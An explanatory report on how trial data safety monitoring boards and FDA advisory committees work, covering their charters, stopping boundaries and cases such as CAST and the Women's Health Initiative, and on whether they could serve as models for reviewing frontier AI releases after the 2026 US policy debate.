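# Data Safety Monitoring Boards and FDA Advisory Committees as Models for AI Deployment Review

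## Who decides and who advises in drug trials, drug approval and AI model release

In the United States, two kinds of outside expert panels review new medicines. While a large trial is running, a data safety monitoring board examines its confidential results and recommends whether the company should continue. If the company later applies for approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may put the evidence before an advisory committee, whose members question the company and the agency's staff in public and usually vote. Both panels only advise. The company decides whether to stop the trial, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.

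People had compared AI regulation with drug regulation for years before the comparison reached the White House in May 2026. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on AI models that could create security vulnerabilities. He said such models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A month earlier, the AI developer Anthropic had revealed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and had given only a handful of partner companies access to it. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) gives the full remark and the events behind it.

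The White House backed away from the comparison the same day, when the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). A week later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) named Wiles and the former AI czar David Sacks among the officials who had played down the remark. By then Hassett had also retreated, telling CNBC on 11 May that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026).

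President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models, and section 3(c) says it cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A month later, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*).

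All of these statements concern the FDA's power to refuse a drug. The advisers involved in drug trials and approval came up much less often, although they are in one way easier to copy, because a company sets up its own monitoring board, usually without being legally required to.

### One drug, from first trial to approval

A company that tests a new tablet for heart failure is the trial's sponsor, meaning the company or institution that runs the trial and is responsible for it. Government institutes and universities can also be sponsors. Before giving anyone the tablet, the sponsor must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the study on hold. The sponsor also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that usually sits at the hospital or university where the study will take place.

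Review boards and monitoring boards are easy to confuse because their names are alike and both exist to protect patients. A review board works mostly from documents, before the first patient enrolls, and judges whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent form tells patients what they are getting into. A monitoring board works from results. *Guidelines for data and safety monitoring for clinical trials* (Dixon, Freedman and colleagues, 2006) explains that the review board also judges the plan for monitoring the trial and can ask for changes, such as adding outsiders to a monitoring committee made up of the trial's own investigators. A review board can also prevent a study from taking place at its institution by refusing to approve it, a power no monitoring board has.

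Researchers first give the tablet to a few dozen people to find a dose they can tolerate (phase I), and then to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works (phase II). Dixon and colleagues write that the trial's own team does the monitoring in most phase I trials, and a partly independent committee does it in most phase II trials. They add that informal monitoring by insiders has worked in a large majority of trials. Fully independent boards mainly monitor phase III, the large trial that should settle whether the drug works.

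For phase III, the sponsor enrolls 4,000 patients, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to the tablet or to a dummy pill, the placebo. The placebo patients are the control group. Because assignment is random, a difference in deaths between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the tablet caused it. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill. Without this blinding, doctors might treat the two groups differently, or record a doubtful symptom in one group but not the other.

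Patients in a trial like this join over several years, and results accumulate long before the end. Suppose that at the halfway point 90 patients on the tablet have died and 120 on placebo. These are interim results, and they are also unblinded data because they show which group took which pill. Somebody ought to look at them. If the gap is real, patients in the control group are dying because they aren't getting the tablet, and if the figures were reversed, the tablet might be killing people. But the gap could also be due to chance. A useless tablet would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, a little under 5 percent of the time, and checking the results repeatedly makes such a gap more likely to appear.

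The people running the trial should not see its interim results. A doctor who knew the results might stop enrolling patients or quietly move some of them onto the drug being tested. An executive who knew them might rewrite the analysis plan or trade the company's shares.

The sponsor appoints a monitoring board, typically a few physicians who know the disease and a statistician, to review interim results on everyone's behalf. According to Dixon and colleagues, the defining features of a phase III board are its members' complete independence from the sponsor and investigators and severe restrictions on access to interim results. The board recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) reports that the FDA sees this recommendation as the board's primary responsibility.

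Data safety monitoring boards have existed since the 1960s, according to RAPS's *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring*. They go by several names, including "data monitoring committee," the term used in the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) cites 21 C.F.R. § 50.24 as the only FDA regulation that requires a board. That section covers emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Other trials use boards because of custom, the policies of funders such as the National Institutes of Health, and the sponsor's wish for a credible trial.

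Suppose the board finds the difference between 90 and 120 deaths inconclusive and recommends continuing the trial. It gives the sponsor the recommendation but not the numbers. Two years later the trial ends with 200 deaths on the tablet and 270 on placebo. The sponsor then learns which patients received the tablet, finds the results encouraging, and applies to the FDA for approval.

FDA staff spend most of a year reviewing an application like this, and they often rerun the sponsor's analyses on individual patient records. During the review, the agency may call a meeting of an advisory committee, in this case the one for heart and kidney drugs. The committee is a panel of outside experts under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that governs such panels across the federal government. The sponsor and FDA reviewers each present their case, and members of the public get time to speak.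 The committee then discusses the evidence and usually votes on questions the agency has written. Afterwards, the FDA either approves the tablet or sends the sponsor a letter explaining why it will not approve the application in its current form. Even a unanimous vote does not legally bind the agency, because its regulations leave action on any matter before a committee to the commissioner's sole discretion.

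| | Monitoring board | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | During the trial | After the trial, before approval |
| Who appoints it | The sponsor | The FDA |
| What members see | Unblinded interim results | Finished results, with analyses by the sponsor and by FDA staff |
| Whether it meets in public | No | Usually |
| Whom it advises | The sponsor | The FDA |
| Who takes the final decision | The sponsor | The FDA |

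As a qualification to the last row, the FDA can halt a trial on its own authority, even if the sponsor would like to continue. The monitoring board does not share this power.

### Who releases an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. A developer might commit to holding back a model until safeguards are ready if tests show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The release decision is the decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers (as Anthropic did with Mythos) or to the developer's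 own staff.

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release an AI model. Federal law requires nothing like a drug application, so a developer may go ahead once it is satisfied. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos may have been responsible, but the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, whereas a drug company must run its trials under FDA rules.

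An AI developer makes both the decision that a sponsor makes about a drug and the decision that the FDA makes. A monitoring board would have an obvious counterpart in AI, since it advises a company and could advise the developer in the same way. An advisory committee advises a public authority that decides whether to approve a drug, and no authority has that job for AI models. A public panel on a frontier model would therefore have to direct its vote to the developer, or wait for a legislature to give a public authority the decision.

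### Seeing, advising, delaying, vetoing

Much of the argument over "vetting" AI models confuses four powers: seeing, advising, delaying and vetoing. A body can see if it has the relevant information before the decision, and it can advise if it can give the decider a recommendation, which the decider is free to reject. It can delay if it can postpone the decision against the decider's wishes, and it can veto if the trial, approval or release cannot go ahead without its consent.

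In the tablet example, different bodies hold these powers. The monitoring board sees more than anyone else, including the sponsor, but it can only advise. If it recommends pausing enrollment, the sponsor decides whether to do so. The advisory committee also only advises, based on evidence that the sponsor and the agency have prepared for it. The review board can veto the start of the study at its institution and can withdraw its approval later. The FDA can delay the trial through the 30-day wait and the hold, and at the end it can refuse to approve the drug. The sponsor can abandon the trial or the drug at any time for its own reasons.

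The White House order of 2 June gives the federal government much less than the veto that Hassett's phrase "proven safe" describes. Under the order, a developer may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. On paper, this lets the government see the model but not block its release. Unlike the 30 days that a sponsor must wait for the FDA before beginning a trial, the arrangement is voluntary.

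In the summer of 2026, practice was less orderly than the written policy. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two advanced models, and it lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, DW reported. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations that the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. Both interventions caused delays, regardless of what the order says about licensing. The administration used export controls in the first case and persuasion in the second, and outside advisers had no formal role in either. There were also few published standards, a complaint that Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) made that June about the administration's interventions in general.

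Hatheway argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. If "consequence" means a veto, then monitoring boards and advisory committees are not meaningful oversight either, though medicine has relied on both for decades. Advice can influence decisions without a veto. A sponsor that ignores its monitoring board will later have to ask the FDA to trust the results of that same trial, and when the FDA overrules an advisory committee, it usually does so after a vote that reporters and investors have watched.

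## What a trial monitoring board may do

In 1967 a group of outside advisers led by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg sent the US National Heart Institute recommendations on running trials at many hospitals at once. The Greenberg Report contained the first proposal for a formal committee to review results during a trial, according to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance. The advisers thought that somebody had to look at interim results for the patients' sake, but that the people who designed and ran the trial could not be fully objective about those results and should not see them. They proposed that outsiders review the results and advise the institute, which would decide whether to end a study early.

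The Coronary Drug Project, which compared several drugs with placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack, was one of the first trials to use such a committee. At first, boards mostly monitored government-funded trials like this one, in which the main outcome was death or serious illness. Drug companies began using them more widely in the 1990s, while statisticians were developing better ways to analyze results repeatedly without raising the risk of a false positive. Since 2006, sponsors have also used boards in trials on newborns and rare diseases, and some have used a single board to monitor every trial of a product.

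### When a trial needs a board

Only one FDA regulation requires a monitoring board: 21 C.F.R. § 50.24, which covers emergency research without consent. Under it, an ethics board may approve a trial only if an independent board will monitor it. Northfield Laboratories ran a trial under this rule from 2003 to 2006, giving a blood substitute to badly injured people on their way to the hospital.

For other trials the FDA only gives advice, but it now recommends boards more widely than it once did. In its 2006 guidance, it told sponsors that most studies did not need a board and that they should reserve boards for large, long or unusually risky trials. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024) found that the agency's 2024 draft dropped most of the language about where boards are unsuitable, including early-phase trials. The FDA now strongly recommends a board whenever patients risk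 death, a heart attack, hospitalization or similar harm. It is less sure about short trials, which may be over before a board can usefully meet.

The 2024 document is still a draft, which the FDA labels "not for implementation" on its page. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the guidances that the agency's drug center issued between January and October 2026. The 2006 guidance therefore remains current, although it does not bind sponsors either.

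Some harms can be detected only by comparing the trial's two groups, and the FDA wants someone independent of the trial to make that comparison, so the sponsor's own safety staff can't do it. If a patient develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction that drugs can cause, a doctor may suspect the tablet being tested from that one case. But if a 75-year-old in a heart failure trial has a heart attack, a doctor can learn almost nothing from the case about whether the tablet caused it, because some patients of that age would have had one anyway.

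The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's academic research, goes further than the FDA and makes boards a condition of funding for some trials. Its June 1998 policy requires a board for any trial at more than one site whose treatment could put participants at risk (NIH, 1998). In *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring* (2000), NIH told investigators to submit a monitoring plan for phase I and II trials as well, though the plan need not include a board. Individual institutes set the details. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), for example, accepts monitoring by the lead investigator and the ethics board for some low-risk studies.

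On 2 November 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would end its requirement for a board in all phase III or multi-site trials, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. Instead, each study would need a monitoring plan that fits its risks and is approved by an NIH institute. The draft would extend that duty to all clinical research that NIH supports. The 1998 policy does not cover studies that are not trials, which make up almost two-thirds of the agency's clinical portfolio, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* (2026). Comments are due by 6 January 2027. If NIH adopts the draft, more studies will have a monitoring plan, but whether a risky trial gets a board will depend on the institute that approves its plan.

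The main international standard is E6, the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common rules. SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) dates the third revision, E6(R3), to January 2025. E6(R3) lets sponsors set up monitoring boards but does not require them to. ICH has since added an annex on decentralized trials and other newer designs, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026).

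### What a charter contains

Since so little law applies, most of what a board may do depends on its charter. Either the sponsor or the board drafts the charter, and the other agrees to it. The FDA wants every member's agreement on record before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. Anyone who wrote the rules after seeing the results could bend them toward a preferred outcome, and readers of the finished trial could not tell. The agency may ask for the charter in advance, and it then usually considers the charter together with the protocol, the plan for running the trial.

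The charter for the heart failure trial in the previous section might call for a board of three cardiologists, a biostatistician and a medical ethicist. The FDA suggests considering an ethicist when the risks to patients are unusually high. It also thinks the chair should have served on a board before and know the agency's rules. The charter records which members vote. It also distinguishes the board's statistician, who votes, from the statistician who prepares the confidential reports and presents them to the board but is not a member.

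A membership clause should also explain how members join, how the sponsor can remove them and how it can disband the board. In its 2024 draft, the FDA adds that the sponsor should tell the agency about any such change and give its reasons. This recommendation matters for independence because a sponsor that dismissed an inconvenient board would be expected to explain why to the agency that will later judge its drug.

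The quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and the FDA recommends defining it by discipline as well as by number. In the example, four members might be enough if they include the biostatistician. Without that condition, the cardiologists and the ethicist could meet to compare 90 deaths with 120 when nobody present could calculate how likely such a gap is to arise by chance.

Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2006 that boards for phase III trials rarely meet more than twice a year and usually fix the dates well in advance. Bad news can arrive between meetings, so a charter should explain when and how the board can call an extra one.

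Most meetings have an open session and a closed session. The sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff can attend the open session, which covers matters such as slow recruitment, late data and patient dropout. Only the board members and the presenting statistician stay for the closed session, in which the board compares results between the groups. The board keeps separate minutes for each session. Afterwards it may call the sponsor back in to hear its recommendation.

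The charter largely determines how the board reaches a decision. The FDA's draft does not specify what majority is needed. The DAMOCLES Study Group, a British-led research project on monitoring boards, published a model charter in *The Lancet* in 2005 that encourages members to seek unanimity and vote only if they cannot reach it. It also advises against routinely reporting the vote count. A sponsor that hears of a three-to-two vote to continue can guess that the results look worrying.

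The charter also lists the planned interim analyses and any stopping boundaries. The board may ask for further analyses, but it should not redesign the trial or decide whether a doubtful case counts as a heart attack, because its members know which group would benefit. For the same reason, if a competitor's similar tablet turned out to cause strokes, the FDA would want the sponsor, which has not seen the interim results, to propose any change to the protocol.

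Boards most often recommend that the trial continue as designed, and the FDA says the written report can then be a single sentence. A board can also recommend a modification, such as excluding patients with weak kidneys, lowering the dose, or telling current patients about a new risk and asking them to consent again. It can recommend pausing enrollment, treatment or both until it has resolved some uncertainty. It can recommend stopping the trial permanently because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show that it works.

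The board sends its recommendation to the sponsor or, if the trial has one, to its steering committee, a group of investigators and other experts that usually includes the sponsor's representatives. When the board recommends a change, it should reveal only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor then informs the ethics boards and the FDA where necessary. A board does not normally speak to the FDA directly, although the agency may ask the sponsor to arrange a conversation if the agency has safety information the board should know about. In 2006 the FDA expected to do this only in rare and urgent cases. Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that the 2024 draft omits this restriction, and they suspect that the agency wants more contact with boards.

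### Whether a board can halt a trial

A monitoring board can recommend stopping a trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision, as the FDA's draft confirms. Hospitals could therefore keep enrolling patients even after a board votes unanimously to stop. News reports often credit a board with halting a trial, but in nearly every such case the board recommended stopping and the sponsor agreed.

Refusing is risky for the sponsor, though, particularly when the board has found harm. Under 21 C.F.R. § 312.32, the sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation has to be reported. If it concludes that the drug may well have caused an increase in serious, unexpected events, it must send that finding to the FDA and to every investigator in the trial. The FDA also asks sponsors to pass on all other safety recommendations, including those about side effects that are not serious. The FDA can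 then order the trial to stop. Once a trial is over, the agency may request the board's records and the data behind each interim analysis, so a sponsor cannot count on keeping a refusal secret.

Ethics boards must also be told of significant new information, and the FDA gives a monitoring board's recommendation as an example. An ethics board can then withdraw its approval at the hospitals it oversees. The doctors treating the patients have their own duties and can stop enrolling. If monitoring board members resign over the sponsor's refusal, the sponsor has to find replacements willing to take over after a public or partly public dispute, and under the 2024 draft it should tell the FDA why the membership changed. The sponsor will also want to publish, and editors and reviewers are likely to ask what the monitoring board advised.

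A sponsor that rejects a board's advice to stop a trial for futility runs less risk of breaking the reporting rules, because those rules concern adverse events and an ineffective drug may cause none. If the board recommends stopping because the drug clearly works, the FDA says only that sponsors "may" discuss the recommendation with the agency.

All of this pressure comes from institutions outside the board. An AI developer in the United States that ignored a monitoring board it had appointed would not have to inform ethics boards or apply for approval later.

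### When sponsors decided for themselves

In July 2020, the board monitoring Celsion's trial of the liver cancer drug ThermoDox recommended that the company consider stopping, but it thought the result uncertain and left the choice to Celsion. The trial's plan called for the board to consider futility if the ratio of the death rate on the drug to the rate in the control group was above 0.900 at the second interim analysis, and the ratio was 0.903. Celsion kept following its patients for several more months and stopped in early 2021. Enrollment had finished long before, so waiting exposed no new patients to the drug.

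Sponsors have also stopped trials without a clear recommendation from the monitoring board. In the Women's Health Initiative, a government study of hormone therapy, board members disagreed in late 2003 about whether to end the trial of estrogen alone. NIH ended it in February 2004, after the results had shown more strokes on estrogen and no protection against heart disease. A board cannot make a sponsor keep funding a trial. The sponsor of CONVINCE, a trial of a blood pressure drug in more than 16,000 patients, closed it two years early for commercial reasons. In a 2003 *JAMA* editorial, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called this a broken pact with researchers and patients.

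None of these is a flat refusal to stop a trial that a board had found harmful. Such refusals may be very rare, given their consequences, but there is too little evidence to estimate how often sponsors reject advice of any kind. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register of trials, has an optional field for whether a trial has a board, but none for what the board recommended or how the sponsor replied. Boards' minutes are confidential, and the FDA does not publish a count of rejections from the records it can request. Known cases tend to come from listed companies, which must tell investors about important news, and from large public trials whose investigators later wrote about them. If a private company refused to make a minor change to a protocol, there would probably be no public record of it.

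### AstraZeneca's announcement of March 2021

The best-known clash between a board and a sponsor was over a press release. AstraZeneca was testing its COVID-19 vaccine in 32,449 adults in the United States, Chile and Peru. Two-thirds received the vaccine and the rest a placebo. AstraZeneca sponsored the trial but had not picked its monitoring board. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had convened one board to monitor several of the vaccine trials the US government was supporting.

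On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19, so vaccinated people fell ill at about a fifth of the rate of people on placebo. The company based this figure on 141 cases counted up to 17 February. The board had already seen later cases, which were less favorable. It wrote to the company and government officials the same day, saying that AstraZeneca had used outdated and potentially misleading data and that the efficacy was more likely between 69 and 74 percent. Shortly after midnight NIAID issued a public statement about the board's concern, without the figures. *The Washington Post* then obtained the letter and reported the range.

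AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from an interim analysis with a cutoff date it had fixed in advance, and promised up-to-date results within 48 hours. It published them on 25 March, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the full trial report that September.

| Figure | Symptomatic cases | Efficacy (95% confidence interval where published) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's announcement, 22 March | 141 | 79% |
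| Board's letter, 22 March | Not public | 69–74% |
| Company's revised announcement, 25 March | 190 | 76% (68–82%) |
| Journal report, September | 203 | 74% (65–81%) |

The vaccine worked well by any of these figures, and the confidence interval around the revised estimate includes the original 79 percent. The final estimate was 74 percent, at the top of the board's range. The company's defense has some merit, because a cutoff fixed in advance prevents a sponsor from choosing a flattering date. But it does not explain why AstraZeneca announced the older figure without mentioning that newer data suggested a lower one.

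The board could compare the claim in AstraZeneca's press release with data that almost nobody else had seen, and it could complain to someone other than the company. It could not withdraw the release or make the company correct it. NIAID publicized the complaint, and AstraZeneca published new figures within three days. A board appointed by the company alone might have had nobody else to write to, and its members' contracts would usually have forbidden them to go to the press.

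## Stopping rules and the trials that boards have stopped

In the heart failure example, the difference between 90 deaths on the tablet and 120 on placebo was statistically significant by the usual standard, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 5 percent of the time. But that standard assumes researchers test the data once, and a board that meets twice a year for several years tests them many times.

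### How repeated looks mislead

If the tablet does nothing, the gap between the groups still drifts up and down by chance as deaths accumulate. At any single look, the gap has a 5 percent chance of being wide enough to seem significant. A board that looks several times and stops at the first significant result has a more than 5 percent chance of being misled, and it never learns whether the gap would have closed again.

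With equally spaced looks, the false-positive rate rises from 5 percent for one look to 8.3 percent for two, 14.2 percent for five and 19.3 percent for ten, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023). The rate for five looks is lower than the 22.6 percent chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials of a useless drug, because each look at a single trial reuses the data from earlier looks. The rate still keeps rising as looks are added, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, put it at 53 percent for 1,000 looks.

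Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials of the 1970s. Investigators had examined interim results in 33 of them, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. The British statistician Klim McPherson had already explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974 that researchers who plan ten looks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent by requiring a significance level of 1.07 percent each time. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, attribute the method's slow uptake partly to the computing of the time, which rarely delivered interim data soon enough to be useful.

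### Boundaries for a trial with five looks

A stopping boundary is a set of stricter thresholds, one for each look. Statisticians usually state them as z-scores. A z-score is the observed difference divided by the typical size of a chance difference. For deaths in two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

z = (deaths on placebo − deaths on the tablet) / √(all deaths)

For 120 deaths against 90, z is 30/√210, or 2.07. A single test at the 5 percent level requires 1.96.

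The Pocock boundary (1977) uses the same critical value at every look at the data, which is 2.41 when five looks are planned. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary (1979) starts high and falls. Its critical value at look k of K is C × √(K/k), where C is 2.04 for five looks. The Haybittle–Peto boundary (1971) sets one very high value for all the interim looks and leaves the final test almost unchanged. John Haybittle suggested a z-score of 3, but many trials now use 3.29, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.1 percent.

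Suppose the heart failure trial is due to end after 470 deaths, with an analysis after every 94. The table gives the critical z-score at each analysis and, in brackets, the smallest difference in deaths between the arms that reaches it. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) lists the same z-scores for the first two boundaries.

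| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 2.41 (24) | 4.56 (46) | 3.29 (32) |
| 2 | 188 | 2.41 (34) | 3.23 (46) | 3.29 (46) |
| 3 | 282 | 2.41 (42) | 2.63 (46) | 3.29 (56) |
| 4 | 376 | 2.41 (48) | 2.28 (46) | 3.29 (64) |
| 5 | 470 | 2.41 (54) | 2.04 (46) | 1.96 (44) |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the same threshold each time the board reviews the data, which is 46 fewer deaths with the tablet than without it. Only an extraordinary drug would reach that threshold early in the trial. By the end, it is barely higher than the 44 that a trial with no interim reviews would need.

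Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier, but a trial that runs to its end needs more patients. In one example from the University of Washington lecture, a trial needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks, 168 with four looks using an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, and 195 with four looks using a Pocock boundary. Pocock later advised against using his boundary.

Haybittle–Peto is the simplest of the three, but it can give odd results. A tablet with 60 fewer deaths than placebo at the fourth look has not crossed the boundary. If the difference shrinks to 44 by the final look, the trial counts as a success, even though more patients died on the tablet than on placebo between the two looks.

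The O'Brien–Fleming rule has critics too. Stallard and colleagues found that it closely matches the reasoning of someone who starts out strongly convinced that the drug is slightly harmful, and they find it hard to imagine anyone with that belief running the trial.

All these O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock values assume equally spaced looks, and a board cannot schedule deaths. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted false-positive rate, called alpha, as a budget. A spending function sets how much of the budget a trial may have used by each point. Progress is measured by the information fraction t, which here is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. A 5 percent test allows 2.5 percent for false findings of benefit and 2.5 percent for false findings of harm. For the benefit half, the function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is:

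A(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The version that approximates Pocock's rule, A(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t), spends much more of the budget early.

With 210 deaths out of 470, t is 0.447 and the first function allows a cumulative 0.08 percent. If this is the board's first look, the critical value is about 3.16, which the tablet would reach with 46 fewer deaths than the comparison group. It has 30 fewer, so the board has good reason to continue. At the end of the trial, with 200 deaths on the tablet against 270 in the comparison group, the z-score is 3.23 and the tablet passes easily.

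A board that follows a stopping boundary sometimes has to continue a trial of an effective drug because the results fall just short of it. In March 1998, *RALES*, a trial of spironolactone for severe heart failure, had a z-score of 3.02 against a critical value of 3.04, according to the table in *Experience collecting interim data on mortality*. The trial continued until August, by which time another 47 patients had died on placebo and 28 on spironolactone.

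### Stopping for futility

A board may also recommend stopping because the trial has little chance of showing that the drug works. Conditional power is the probability that the trial will end in a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. The University of Washington gives the formula as:

CP = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t)]

Here c is the critical value at the end of the trial, and θ is the trial's average final z-score if the assumption were true. A trial designed to have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the hoped-for benefit has a θ of about 3.24.

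Suppose the 210 deaths had split evenly between the two groups. Conditional power is still 37 percent if the tablet works as well as the sponsor hoped from then on, but 0.3 percent if it has no effect. A board that sees only one of these figures could easily be misled, so it usually asks for several. With 115 deaths on the tablet and 95 on placebo, conditional power is only 6 percent even under the hopeful assumption. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives the usual cutoff as between 10 and 20 percent.

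Checking a trial for futility does not raise the false-positive rate, because a trial stopped for futility does not lead to a claim of benefit. The risk is that the board will stop a trial of a drug that works.

### Why harm needs less proof

The FDA expects boards to demand less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A finding of benefit may lead doctors to give the drug to millions of people, and another placebo trial is hard to run afterwards. Stopping for harm protects the volunteers, who agreed to take an unproven drug and have the most to lose while the board waits for certainty. A sponsor can abandon a new drug once it loses confidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, without proving that the drug kills people.

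A lower bar produces more false alarms, and a board that compares dozens of side effects will find some that look worse on the drug by chance. Future patients lose if a false alarm ends the development of a useful drug. The FDA therefore accepts that a board may want firmer evidence of a side effect when the drug also seems to be working. A board may also need firmer evidence if doctors already prescribe the drug widely and will not stop because of weak evidence.

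Boards treat boundaries as guidance, partly because no formula can settle such trade-offs. Pocock wrote in 1978 that investigators would never accept a significance test as the only criterion for stopping, and Ciolino and colleagues still advise boards to read interim results alongside what else they know about the trial. In 2018 the board of CIRT, a trial of the anti-inflammatory drug methotrexate in heart patients, recommended stopping for futility although conditional power was 28 percent, above the usual cutoff for stopping. The results had crossed a separate futility boundary, the drug had not reduced a key marker of inflammation, and similar trials had found smaller effects than CIRT was designed to detect.

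Judgment after the fact can also become an excuse. *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses* (Mossop, Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) suggests showing boards simulated interim results before the trial begins, so that members can argue about what they would do before any patient's treatment depends on their decision.

### CAST, 1989

Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than those without. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the irregular beats, and the FDA had approved the first two on that evidence. Many doctors assumed the drugs also saved lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption.

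Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient until one suppressed the irregular beats, which worked in about 80 percent of cases. The trial then randomly assigned those patients to that drug or a matching placebo, and counted sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they proposed a test that could detect only benefit. The board halved their proposed false-positive rate and later added a boundary for harm.

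In September 1988 the board compared the groups under the labels X and Y, having chosen not to know which was which. Group X had 3 deaths or arrests among 576 patients, and group Y had 19 among 571. The z-score for the difference was 3.43, and the University of Washington calculates that the plan the board had just approved would have put the stopping boundary at 3.22. Members decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was taking the drugs, and stayed blinded.

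By April 1989, there had been 13 deaths and cardiac arrests in one group and 35 in the other. The board asked which group was which and learned that the group with 35 had been taking the drugs. The z-score was 3.22 in the direction of harm, past a boundary of 2.97. Even if the drugs prevented a quarter of deaths and arrests from then on, the trial's conditional power, its chance of showing a benefit given the results so far, was only about 10 percent. The board checked for mislabeled pills and faulty randomization, found neither, and had encainide and flecainide dropped from the trial. In the preliminary report, published that August, 56 of 730 patients on those two drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo.

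The University of Washington lecture treats the board's blinding as a mistake, because members spent their time debating what they would do if the results pointed the other way. Some patients probably died because of the seven-month wait, but the figures also show why boards are wary of early results. The ratio was more than six to one in September, but 16 to 10 among the 26 patients who died or had an arrest between the two meetings.

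Moricizine looked harmless, so the trial continued with that drug alone, in sicker patients and with a looser boundary for harm. It ended in 1991, after 15 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 3 on placebo in the first two weeks of treatment.

### The Women's Health Initiative, 2002

By the 1990s millions of American women were taking hormones after menopause, partly because observational studies had linked hormones to 40 to 50 percent less heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or to placebo. The board later split over a separate trial of estrogen alone.

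The trial's designers thought hormones might prevent heart disease and fractures but cause breast cancer. They allowed a 2.5 percent false-positive rate for benefit and 5 percent for harm, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for both. They planned a global index that combined the main benefits and harms. By May 2001 the board was convinced that the trial would not show a benefit for the heart, but it let the trial continue because only a clear result would change what doctors prescribed.

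On 31 May 2002 the z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, exceeding the boundary of 2.32, and the global index also indicated harm. The board recommended stopping the trial about three years early. In *JAMA* that July, the investigators reported 166 invasive breast cancers on hormones and 124 on placebo, and 164 cases of coronary heart disease against 122. Women on hormones had fewer hip fractures, 44 against 62, and fewer colorectal cancers, while total deaths hardly differed between the groups.

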